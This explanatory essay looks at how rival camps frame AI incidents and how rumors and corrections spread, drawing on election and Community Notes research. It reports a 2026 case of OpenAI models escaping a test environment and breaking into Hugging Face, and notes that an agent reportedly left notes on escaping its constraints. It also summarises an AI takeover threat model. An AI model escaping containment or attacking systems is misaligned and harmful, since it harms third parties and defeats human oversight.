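# How rival camps explain AI incidents before the facts are known

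## Incidents, rumors and the camps that interpret them

An AI incident is an event involving an AI system or company that people report as harmful, alarming or significant while its causes are still unclear, such as a model's odd behaviour in a test or the sudden dismissal of a chief executive. People start explaining it publicly within hours, usually before anyone outside the company has seen the evidence, and their explanations tend to follow existing divisions of opinion.

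On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, published in The Economist two days later, called the board's reasons "unclear" and reported rumors about Altman's side projects and the pace of commercial releases. It still presented the firing as the sharpest sign so far of a struggle between "doomers", who think unchecked AI could end humanity, and "boomers", who want the technology to move faster. Apart from the rumors, the article's only link between the firing and that struggle was OpenAI's hybrid structure, a non-profit with a profit-seeking subsidiary. Other commentators also linked the firing to ideology, and a University of Edinburgh commentary noted that the lack of clarity fed this speculation.

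The story of doomers against boomers is a frame, a ready-made idea of what kind of event has occurred, which determines what counts as relevant evidence and who is to blame. Someone who accepts it will look up the board members' philosophical connections, while someone who suspects an ordinary boardroom quarrel will want to see the correspondence. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of articles and posts. It describes "framing contests", in which rival groups promote their favoured frames during unsettled times, and lists whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the three main debates. A first framing is an interpretation that becomes common before the main facts are public, as the ideological account of the firing did over one weekend.

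A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on while trying to understand an uncertain event. Calling the talk about Altman's side projects a rumor in this sense does not imply that it was true or false. In *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues compared the standard scholarly definitions and found that none requires a rumor to be false.

A disclosure is a company's or institution's own public account of an incident. For example, OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A correction is a later statement, by the source or by others, that an earlier claim was false, incomplete or missing a condition. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot deleted a firm's records, and the firm adds the next day that the records were copies made for a test, the firm's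 statement is a correction even though the newspaper invented nothing.

People often call all early mistakes "misinformation", but different kinds of mistake need different remedies. The Hugging Face intrusion gave rise to three kinds. Some people said that OpenAI had staged the attack as publicity, a factual claim that logs and witnesses can disprove if it is false. Others repeated that the models "escaped", which is true but omits that OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails to run the test. A person can also have every fact right and still put the event in the wrong frame. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, makes this point against those who took the intrusion as proof that a machine had grown too powerful: "conceding that the incident happened is not the same as conceding the frame." Errors of this last kind are the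 hardest to correct, because two people can agree on the whole timeline and still disagree about what kind of event it describes, and no single document will settle that disagreement.

### The camps

A camp is a loose group of people who already share a view of AI's main danger or promise and tend to interpret new events through it. The Economist counted two camps. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) counts three, distinguished by what each regards as the risk: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. The comparison has a thin basis, one manifesto-like text per group, and the paper calls the result a snapshot. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues published a similar list in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the University of Stuttgart's summary of their article, *What are the dominant narratives about generative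 AI?* (2024), they found narratives of existential risk, acceleration and immediate societal harm, and added a fourth that balances the risks.

Neither list has a separate category for people who doubt that the technology is as powerful as others suppose. Oldenburg and Papyshev partly include them among the critical scholars. But after an incident, a critic of present harms may accept a company's report of what its model did and ask who got hurt, whereas a sceptic doubts the report.

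The safety camp worries most about losing control of advanced AI, including risks to human survival. Its central idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of machines that improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide readership in 2014. Many members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The camp's oldest large organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

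This camp has a fairly exact forecast of the event it fears. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Yudkowsky's argument into numbered premises: developers train AI on machines connected to the internet; security systems have both human and technical holes; and a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit them, reach a less controlled computing cluster and improve itself there unobserved until it could kill everyone. Anyone who holds that forecast will naturally see a model that leaves its test environment as an early instance of what it describes. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

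The present-harms camp gives priority to the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the camp to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. Its members see the root problem as social, and they hold developers responsible for what they build. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded one of the camp's prominent institutions, the Distributed AI Research Institute. The camp expects incidents in which a hiring system wrongly rejects applicants, or a company cuts corners at the expense of people with little power to object.

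It also expects alarm about the future to crowd out such cases. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the "Distraction Argument", the claim that money, talent and attention spent on improbable catastrophes are lost to people whom AI is already harming. The University of Zurich describes experiments in which Emma Hoes and Gilardi showed people apocalyptic warnings about AI and found that their concern about present threats persisted. This is evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public, but it does not show whether they distract funders and legislators, who have fixed budgets and calendars.

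Accelerationists think AI should advance quickly and that fear and regulation are the greater danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace accelerationism to the libertarian culture of Silicon Valley and draw on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who maintains that more technology can solve any material problem. In his view, builders drive progress and regulators impede it. Accelerationists therefore watch for overreactions, in which frightened people stop useful work. Andreessen saw one in Altman's firing. Within two days, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, found him furious at the "doomer" movement.

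The sceptics think claims about AI's power, including alarming ones, are mostly exaggeration or marketing. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) places himself in a line of critics that includes Mortimer Taube, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum built a simple chat program called ELIZA in 1966 and was astonished when people credited it with empathy. Rehak argues that AI systems have no intentions of their own and that talk of their "acting" diverts attention from the organisations responsible. This argument does not depend on his account of the technology, which has aged badly. He describes language models as recombining their input texts into statistical averages, which is hard to reconcile with models that find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and use it to break into a company.

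Sceptics expect alarming stories about AI to prove less alarming when examined. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this had happened in 2026. The AI company Anthropic had called its Mythos model too dangerous to release, the company's valuation rose, and two months later it put the model on sale with added guardrails. These events are consistent with his suspicion, but also with a real danger that the guardrails reduced.

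Many people belong to none of these camps or to several. Bristow and colleagues describe "ethics" and "alignment" as stereotypes of two groups that overlap and disagree internally, and they list much common ground, including distrust of technology companies and support for regulation. The Economist conceded that Altman seemed to sympathise with both of the sides it described and that Meta and Apple fitted neither neatly. *Against Credulous AI Hype* makes the sceptics' case about Mythos on an effective altruism forum, where one would expect the safety view. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the critic Paris Marx (2026) is sceptical about rogue machines and warns of the environmental damage the companies do.

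The loudest voices also represent researchers poorly. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* only 3% of those surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it did not reach the top ten concerns. (The figure measures what worries people most, so it does not show that the other 97% think the risk is negligible.)

The camps differ in commercial position as well as belief. The Economist observed that the firms it called doomers tended to be early leaders with proprietary models, while those it called boomers tended to be catching up and to prefer open-source software. According to the Hertie School's summary, Gilardi and colleagues also warn that narratives about AI may reflect commercial and political interests.

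One common explanation of incidents, the control-failure reading, is that they show careless people and weak safeguards more than a powerful machine. It isn't tied to any one camp. Klonick found that some people were in awe of the models that broke into Hugging Face, others were frightened by them, and a number of security professionals were unimpressed by the people in charge. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". This reading suits sceptics and the present-harms camp, but safety researchers can hold it too, because they fear that laboratories will fail to contain their models.

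### Criti-hype and the reply to it

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the word to the regulation of software that cannot do what its sellers promise, such as "emotion AI", which supposedly detects what people feel. Campaigners who warn that emotion AI will manipulate whole populations are assuming that it works. A law written around that warning may fail to protect job applicants who are rejected because the product is faulty. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act leaned towards addressing mass manipulation in this way, until advocates drew attention to the ordinary harms.

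By the autumn of 2026 several writers were describing predictions of human extinction as marketing. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that such warnings also sell the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read insiders' warnings as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* sees evidence of bad faith in the contrast with the nuclear industry, which knew about catastrophic risk but always played it down. That contrast is at least as good evidence against the marketing explanation, because if terror sold reactors, somebody in the nuclear industry would presumably have tried it. One possible explanation for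 why AI executives talk differently is that some of them believe what they say.

Admitting a loss of control is also a strange way to advertise. OpenAI's models attacked one of its partners, the company did not notice for several days, and law enforcement became involved. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, on the absurdity of a sales pitch in which the product goes out of control and commits felonies. Casey Newton made the same argument in *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column that opens by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

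This refutes the claim that OpenAI staged the break-in, which Klonick never made. She argues that OpenAI got into trouble through its own negligence and described the trouble "in the register of awe", so its apology also served as an advertisement. She notes that OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face, its victim, in a programme that gives access to the defensive abilities of the same models. Newton also considers this stronger argument and doubts that any benefit could outweigh the damage. Jake Williams of the consultancy IANS Research pointed to that damage when he asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. OpenAI's own disclosure of the lowered guardrails, on which the control-failure reading depends, also counts somewhat against Klonick's argument.

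Neither side of this exchange can settle how dangerous the models are. A company may profit from a real danger, and it may also sincerely fear one that does not exist. The charge of criti-hype is about who gains from a description, and at most it is a reason to check the description before repeating it.

### Why AI incidents breed rumor

The camps help to explain which way people lean. Why there is so much talk in the first place is an older question, and the most familiar answer comes from the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman. In 1947 they proposed what they called the basic law of rumor:

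R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because i and a are multiplied, R is close to zero when the subject is trivial or the evidence is clear, however large the other factor is.

American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* illustrates the law with a panic over car windshields in Washington State. Residents of Bellingham found small pits in the glass and blamed teenagers with BB guns. As people in nearby towns looked and found pits too, they began to suspect sand fleas and cosmic rays, and then fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week drivers around Seattle, 145 kilometres away, were reporting damage. Anyone could see the pits, but nobody could tell what had caused them, and the possibility of fallout made the cause important.

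The law is weaker as science than its fame suggests. Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's earlier work on how people make predictions, not from research on rumor. Importance proved hard to measure, and the formula leaves out emotion, which later researchers added. The role of importance has some experimental support. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in an unclear situation and found that people passed it on far more, and speculated more freely, when the issue was important. They found no sign that the planted rumor became distorted as it spread, although laboratory studies in which people retold a story one after another had led them to expect it. Critics have since added that the people talking often create the ambiguity themselves, rather than simply responding to it. The law is best treated as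 a rule of thumb about where to expect rumor.

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani thought of rumor as a form of collective problem-solving. When people want more news than the official channels supply, they improvise it by pooling what they know and arguing over what would make sense of it. This may go badly or well. Hugging Face, for example, correctly suspected a leading AI laboratory of the intrusion before any laboratory had admitted to it. Shibutani's account also implies, more clearly than the formula does, that rumor depends on the supply of news people are willing to use, so a late or distrusted statement may do little to quiet it.

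AI incidents rank high in both importance and ambiguity, Allport and Postman's two factors. They matter to investors, who have fortunes at stake, and to each camp, which sees a possible test of its long-standing predictions. They are ambiguous because private companies hold the logs, test settings and internal messages. Klonick points out that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a laboratory runs internally, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began. Hugging Face reported an autonomous attacker five days before OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own. Unnamed sources told the news agency Reuters that an agent had left notes on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, but Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the intrusion.

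Official statements do not necessarily make an incident less ambiguous either. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport advises readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders can verify them. That is a reasonable rule for a reader who has been misled before. But while outsiders have no access to the evidence, a reader who follows the rule has to guess nearly as much after a company's statement as before it.

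## What records of online talk show about rumors and corrections

Social media posts are time-stamped, so when people guess about an unclear event there, researchers can recover the order in which evidence, explanations and corrections appeared. This is hard to do with word of mouth. The most detailed work of this kind concerns American elections, where researchers have traced, post by post, how people attach a frame to a piece of evidence. There has been no comparable study of AI incidents. The election findings may not all apply to AI incidents, because elections, unlike AI incidents, have two organised sides and a known date.

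### Accurate evidence in misleading frames

In *What Is Going On?*, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron (2025) argue that the evidence in online rumors is often accurate, and that rumors mislead mostly because of how people combine evidence with a frame. Their evidence-frame model joins two older bodies of theory.

According to the psychologist Gary Klein's data-frame theory, people make sense of a situation when a few observations bring a frame to mind, which then guides what they notice next and how they interpret it. A driver who hears a rattle and suspects a loose exhaust will listen for the rattle over bumps. If it comes only on corners, the driver can explain away the mismatch or try another frame.

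Framing theory comes from the study of politics and social movements, and deals with the frames people offer one another. According to Robert Entman, to frame a situation is to emphasize some parts of it to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, who is at fault and what to do. Robert Benford and David Snow studied how activists use such frames to win supporters. Together, the two theories describe how one person can post an observation, another can supply a frame for it, and a third can dispute that frame, all in public. Kate Starbird gave the practical lesson in a 2025 lecture, *A Spotlight on Rumors*: "people are misled not just by bad facts, but also by faulty frames."

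The study drew on tweets collected live on 8 and 9 November 2022, during the midterm elections. It sampled 479 of about 1.8 million tweets on the Arizona vote for close reading. The sample had ten groups, including the 20 most-quoted tweets, random picks from the top 100 and top 500, the comments people added when quoting them, and 60 tweets chosen at random as a baseline. Three coders recorded whether each tweet was relevant, what evidence it offered, how it interpreted that evidence, and whether it added, escalated, agreed with or countered a frame.

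One of their main examples is a video from Maricopa County, where ballot-reading machines were failing at about a fifth of the voting centres. *Missteps, Mistakes, and Misinformation About Maricopa County* (Agajanian, Schafer and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the day's events.

1. Early on election morning, a poll worker explained the problem with the machines to voters, on camera.
2. Between 7:22 and 7:33, three senior figures at the conservative group Turning Point USA posted the video on Twitter.
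3. At 8:11 the county's elections department advised voters that they could still vote by putting their ballots in a locked box, "Box 3", for counting later. At 8:52 it posted a video in which officials said how many sites had the problem and that they were working on it.
4. Kelli Ward, who chaired the state Republican party, told her followers to ignore this advice, and instead to hand back ("spoil") their ballots and try again until a machine accepted one. Other users speculated that officials would discard or alter the Box 3 ballots when they counted them "downtown".
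5. In the afternoon Kari Lake, the Republican candidate for governor, implied that someone had deliberately broken the machines in Republican areas. Donald Trump called the delays a deliberate attempt to steal the election.

The county confirmed the next day that some printers had made marks too faint for the machines to read. The problem affected an estimated 17,000 ballots, less than 7% of those cast on election day. A judge who was asked to extend voting hours found no evidence that anyone had lost the chance to vote. Observers watched the central count, and both parties took part in the chain of custody. The video was accurate, and the official explanation was prompt and substantially right. The accusation of fraud came from an assumption about motive that nothing in the video supported.

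A month earlier, Starbird's group and colleagues at Stanford had named this move "implied intentionality". CNN (2022) quoted their warning that people can exploit honest mistakes to suggest a plan. The claim that OpenAI staged the Hugging Face break-in follows the same pattern but accuses different people.

By five in the afternoon, the three posts of the video had collected more than 80,000 retweets, quotes and replies, and the county's two posts had 9,214. The ratio is almost nine to one, but it compares reactions, including hostile ones, and does not directly measure how many people saw or believed either account. The most-shared links in the discussion led to the county's websites, but Agajanian and colleagues found that six of the ten most retweeted posts linking to the most-shared sites included or amplified misleading claims about Box 3.

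Among the 479 coded tweets, 82% of the highly quoted ones asserted some evidence, compared with 45% of those in the random baseline. The baseline had only 60 tweets, so its figure could be off by about 13 points either way, but the gap would still be wide. Of the tweets about election administration, 94% contained a frame, but only about 39% stated it outright, and influential accounts did so less often than others. When a quoted tweet had no explicit frame, the comments routinely supplied one, and it was always about poor election integrity. Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron call this "call and response". It lets a prominent person post a true video and leave the accusation to the audience, although the tweets cannot show whether the person intended that.

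More comments countered the frame of the tweet they quoted (27%) than escalated it (17%), but overall, frames of poor election integrity outnumbered frames of sound integrity by 78% to 12%. The sample covered two days in one state and was weighted towards popular tweets, so these figures describe what was prominent in the conversation more than what most users said. If AI incidents work similarly, confirming that a leaked log is genuine will settle only a small part of the argument about it.

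The frames people supplied in Arizona were mostly old. Early one morning in 2020, a man unloaded a black case of a newscaster's camera equipment from a van outside a vote-counting centre in Detroit. Within hours, people were describing a delivery of fake ballots. In *New Election, Same Old Story*, Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026) coded 568 election rumors from 2020 and 2022 for recurring elements such as suspicious containers, corrupt officials and late-night deliveries. They found that 70% of the rumors had an actor, an object and an action, which they call a proper "grammar". About 71% also came with a suggested remedy, such as an audit, a lawsuit or an end to postal voting.

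The 70% deserves some caution because the coders worked mainly from summaries by a language model, which the researchers had told to look for actors, claims and alleged actions. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have overemphasised these. Accusations also almost always involve an actor and an action. The proposed remedies are more informative, because an accusation doesn't have to include one. They suggest that by the time a rumor is large enough to study, people are often already using it to argue for a policy they may have wanted beforehand.

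### Speed and reach

The best-known claim about rumors online is that lies travel faster than the truth. It rests largely on *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets. About three million people took part in them, and six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed.

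False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. They were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. False cascades also had longer chains of retweets. Automated accounts didn't explain the difference, because they spread both kinds at about the same rate. The paper's preferred explanation was novelty, since false stories differed more from what users had recently seen and replies to them expressed more surprise.

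Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021). They objected that the measures are not independent, since a cascade of 10,000 people will usually be deeper and broader than a cascade of 100, whatever it is about. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in shape under the same method, so the method does not inevitably remove such differences.

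False stories in this collection did grow larger than true ones, and Juul and Ugander's result is consistent with both kinds spreading by much the same process, with false stories a little more infectious. In the simplest model, each post prompts on average r further posts, and if r is below 1 the average cascade has 1/(1 − r) posts in total. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore doubles the average cascade from 5 posts to 10, though people are only one eighth more willing to pass the story on. The speed figure may also partly reflect size, since a cascade on its way to 50,000 people will normally pass 1,500 sooner than one that stops at 2,000.

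The records don't support the idea that falsehoods spread through a network in a distinctive way that would let a platform recognise them from the shape of their spread alone. The selection of stories may also have skewed the data, since fact-checkers choose what to check and probably skip most dull truths. Vosoughi and colleagues tested for this with a second sample of stories that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and found a similar pattern.

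For AI incidents, the larger difficulty is sorting stories into true and false. The Maricopa video would count as true, and so would "OpenAI's models escaped", whether or not it mentioned that the guardrails had been lowered. Comparing true stories with false ones therefore shows little about true stories that are misleadingly framed or that lose a condition as they are retold.

### Whether crowds correct themselves

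Starbird reports that in more than a dozen studies of crises between 2013 and 2016, her team found that the online crowd was "rarely self-correcting" and that rumors repeatedly spread faster than verified facts. The team had expected a "self-correcting crowd", in which users would spot falsehoods quickly and the truth would rise to the top. The first study covered about ten million tweets on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when mostly well-meaning users tried to identify the bombers and accused innocent people.

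Earlier findings were more encouraging. *Twitter Under Crisis*, by Marcelo Mendoza, Barbara Poblete and Carlos Castillo, compared tweets about seven confirmed stories and seven false ones after the 2010 earthquake in Chile. About half of the tweets on the false stories denied them, while hardly any denied the true ones. This suggests that Twitter users can collectively tell true stories from false ones.

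Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Arkaitz Zubiaga and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads*, followed 330 rumor threads from nine news events and compared what users said before and after each rumor was resolved. Once someone had debunked a false rumor, users readily denied it. Before that, they tended to support every rumor, whether it later proved true or false. So a crowd that is bad at producing a correction can still be good at spreading one. After an AI incident, the facts needed for a correction are often held inside a company, where the crowd can't get them.

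Publishing the facts early may not stop a rumor. In the 2020 election, voters in several states worried that the Sharpie pens provided at polling stations would bleed through and spoil their ballots. Arizona officials explained on election day that the ballots were designed for such pens. Starbird describes how the talk still moved from worry to suspicion, and then to an accusation that officials meant to disenfranchise Trump voters. The accusation took off when accounts with millions of followers picked it up, just after Fox News had called Arizona for Joe Biden. Trump's supporters now had a loss to explain, though the information about the pens hadn't changed. Starbird's team calls such influential accounts "newsbrokers". *Being Sensemakers* (Tomson, Starbird and colleagues, 2025) describes them as gathering videos, photographs and testimony and supplying the frames their audiences use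 to interpret them.

### Community Notes and the cost of delay

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), tries to organise this kind of crowd correction. Volunteers propose a note under a misleading post, and other volunteers rate it. X displays the note only if volunteers who have usually disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. The rule is meant to keep one political side from using notes against the other, but it delays notes until volunteers from both sides have rated them.

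Two 2024 papers by Yuwei Chuai and different groups of colleagues reached different results about Community Notes on X, but both can be right because they measured different things. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that the roll-out reduced engagement with misleading posts in general, most of which never got a note in time. *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* measured what happened to a post once its note was visible. Using about 238,000 cascades, it estimated that a displayed note cut further spread by 62% on average. Both papers suggested that notes came too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

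In *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts Reduces the Sharing of False News*, Thomas Renault and colleagues (2024) found that context notes cut retweets by almost half and made authors 80% more likely to delete the post. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin, Johan Ugander and Martin Saveski (2025) followed some 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. They used other posts to estimate how each noted post would have spread without its note. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and views by about 14%. Over a post's whole life, including the time before the note, the reductions were between 11% and 12% for reposts and less than 6% for views.

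*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Olesya Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.8 million notes. Only 11.5% won enough agreement to be published, on average about 66 hours after the post. A few very late notes can raise an average like that, so the typical published note probably appeared sooner.

A simple calculation shows why delay matters so much. Suppose the rate at which a post gains views halves every h hours. Then the share of all its eventual views that it has gained by hour t is

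1 − 2^(−t/h)

If the rate of views halves every 3 hours and a correction arrives after 15 hours, the rate has halved five times by then. The share of views still to come is 1/32, so about 97% came before the correction.

Real values for h are often shorter. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer et al., 2023) estimated that the median tweet gets half of its views within about 80 minutes. In the Maricopa case, the measured values of t were 49 minutes from the first copy of the video to the county's first post and 90 minutes to its fuller explanation. Few institutions could respond faster, but with a half-life of 80 minutes, the video would already have reached about 35% of its audience by the first post and 54% by the explanation.

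With a half-life of 80 minutes and a delay of 66 hours, the formula leaves essentially no views for a note to affect. That can't be right for noted posts, since Slaughter and colleagues did find a reduction over the whole life of a post. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how much was left. If notes cut later reposts by 46%, and total reposts by about 11.5%, then around a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared. The same division for views gives around two-fifths. (This treats averages over thousands of posts as though they described one typical post, so it is only a guide.)

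Posts that attract notes evidently last longer than typical tweets, and large accounts can revive them. A post that had gained three-quarters of its reposts after 15 hours would have a half-life of seven and a half hours under the formula.

For such a post, halving the note's delay would prevent as many reposts as doubling its persuasiveness. If the note appeared after seven and a half hours, half of the reposts would still be to come, and cutting those by 46% would remove 23% of the total. Keeping the old delay but doubling the cut to 92% would also remove 23%.

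The calculation applies only to a correction attached to a particular post. When a company publishes its own account of an AI incident several days later, the original posts have already had nearly all their views, but the new account is itself news and starts its own cascade. Whether it reaches the people who saw the first version depends on who shares it. Some of the people it reaches may still reason from the first version, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

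### Large studies of talk about AI

Research on talk about AI has mostly measured attitudes and topics over months. In *Winning and Losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed about 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. They classified each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT and identified users' occupations and countries. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to tweet about it early and favourably, while people whose work is mainly writing started later and were more sceptical.

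Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the conversation about ChatGPT became more critical over those two months mainly because the people taking part changed, rather than because people tried it and were disappointed. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts speak in the first week, 80% of them favourably, and 1,000 newcomers join them in the second week, 40% of them favourably. Approval falls from 80% to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. The same thing can happen after an incident, so a headline about opinion turning against a company may only reflect the arrival of a different camp. Finding out whether people changed their minds requires following the same accounts over time.

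Culture mattered too. Users in more individualistic countries were expected to be earlier and more positive, but they were earlier and more negative. A launch is very different from an accident, because OpenAI chose the moment and anyone could try the product and check what others said about it.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with AI incidents. The team, most of whom work at Google, took 5.7 million posts written on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a Gemini model to pick out about 575,000 on harms from AI. The model then sorted these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Some kinds of complaint spiked around specific platform events, while others grew steadily, including complaints about privacy and security breaches by AI agents, premature adoption of AI at work, and grief when a company discontinues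 an AI companion.

Two features of the method make the numbers less firm than they look. To check the filter, the researchers read 100 posts, 50 that the model had marked as describing AI harms and 50 that it had not. The model's precision was 70%, meaning that 35 of the first 50 really were about AI harms. If that holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not, although the authors rely on the later sorting to remove such errors. The reported recall, the share of true cases that the filter catches, was 97%, but that applies to the evenly divided sample. It corresponds to one missed post among the 50 that the model rejected. The same rate among the 5.1 million rejected posts would mean about 100,000 missed cases and a recall nearer 80%. (A single post is a very thin basis for that estimate too.)

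Some of the growth could also come from how the team selected its 1,000 forums. It chose them by how much of their talk concerned AI harms in May and June 2026, then traced them back to January 2025. A forum that was full of such complaints in early 2025 but had since moved on to other topics would probably not have made the list. A sudden spike is harder to explain this way.

The omissions matter more for studying rumors. The dataset leaves out comments, where most challenges and corrections on Reddit appear, and posts under 50 words, which probably include much of the first reaction to news. It counts fears as well as injuries if the post expresses real distress, so a spike after an event may mean that people were harmed, or that they read about it and were frightened.

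The study of framing contests by Anthis and colleagues covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2024. They used a computer to group newspaper articles and tweets into topics, then interviewed AI professionals about those topics in 2021 and 2023. Besides the dispute over speed, they found contests over whether developers design AI from the top down or let abilities emerge from scale, and over whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a mind. Interviewees also struggled with how to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society. Whether people see AI as a tool or a mind can affect whether they respond to an incident by asking who misused the system or what it wanted. But the study tracks frames over years and among professionals, so it can't show which frame people used first after a given event, or whether later facts led them to drop it.

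Databases of AI incidents provide little evidence of how people explain an incident before the facts are known. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor lists over 17,000 incidents from international news, and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports. Both depend largely on published coverage, so an incident usually enters them after journalists have decided what kind of event it was. Researchers have also mapped the network around the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but that letter was a planned campaign rather than a reaction to an incident.

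No published study has followed the rumors about an AI incident from the first hour. Such a study would need to collect posts and replies live, code them for evidence and frame as the Arizona work did, and record when each fact became public. Part of the obstacle is access to data. The election studies and the ChatGPT study relied on data that Twitter gave researchers cheaply or free, but the company ended that access in 2023, before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. For the firing and events since, the early record consists mostly of what journalists and participants happened to save.

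Even a complete record of what people posted wouldn't necessarily show what they believed. Trump's claim in a 2024 debate that immigrants in Ohio were eating pets began with a neighbour's false suspicion on Facebook, and it spread partly as memes and a song. Starbird notes that many of those repeating it were laughing. Some people believed the claim, while others enjoyed it or wanted to help their candidate, and a count of reposts doesn't separate these groups. Someone who repeats a camp's account of an AI incident may likewise be stating a belief or showing which side they are on. A person who reads a correction, accepts it and posts nothing also looks the same in the data as a person who never saw it.

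## What experiments show about group loyalty, first framings and corrections

Experiments can test directly whether a message changes what people believe. Researchers randomly choose who sees a claim, a frame or a correction, then question everyone in private. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Few such experiments concern AI, so much of the evidence comes from studies about nanotechnology, American politics and a fictional fire.

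### Values and unfamiliar technology

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 1,862 Americans in December 2006, when nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was new to most Americans. Everyone read a short definition. About 350 people also read two paragraphs of balanced information, one on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and one on possible harms, such as toxic particles and invisible monitoring devices. All participants then weighed the risks against the benefits on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant more benefit relative to risk.

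The experiment tested two competing predictions. Polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, which suggested that information would make everyone more favourable. According to the rival theory, cultural cognition, people fit their factual beliefs about a risk to their values. On this view, individualists resist warnings about technology because the warnings would justify restraints on business, while egalitarians readily accept them because they blame business for inequality. A questionnaire placed participants on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian.

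| Group | Definition only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

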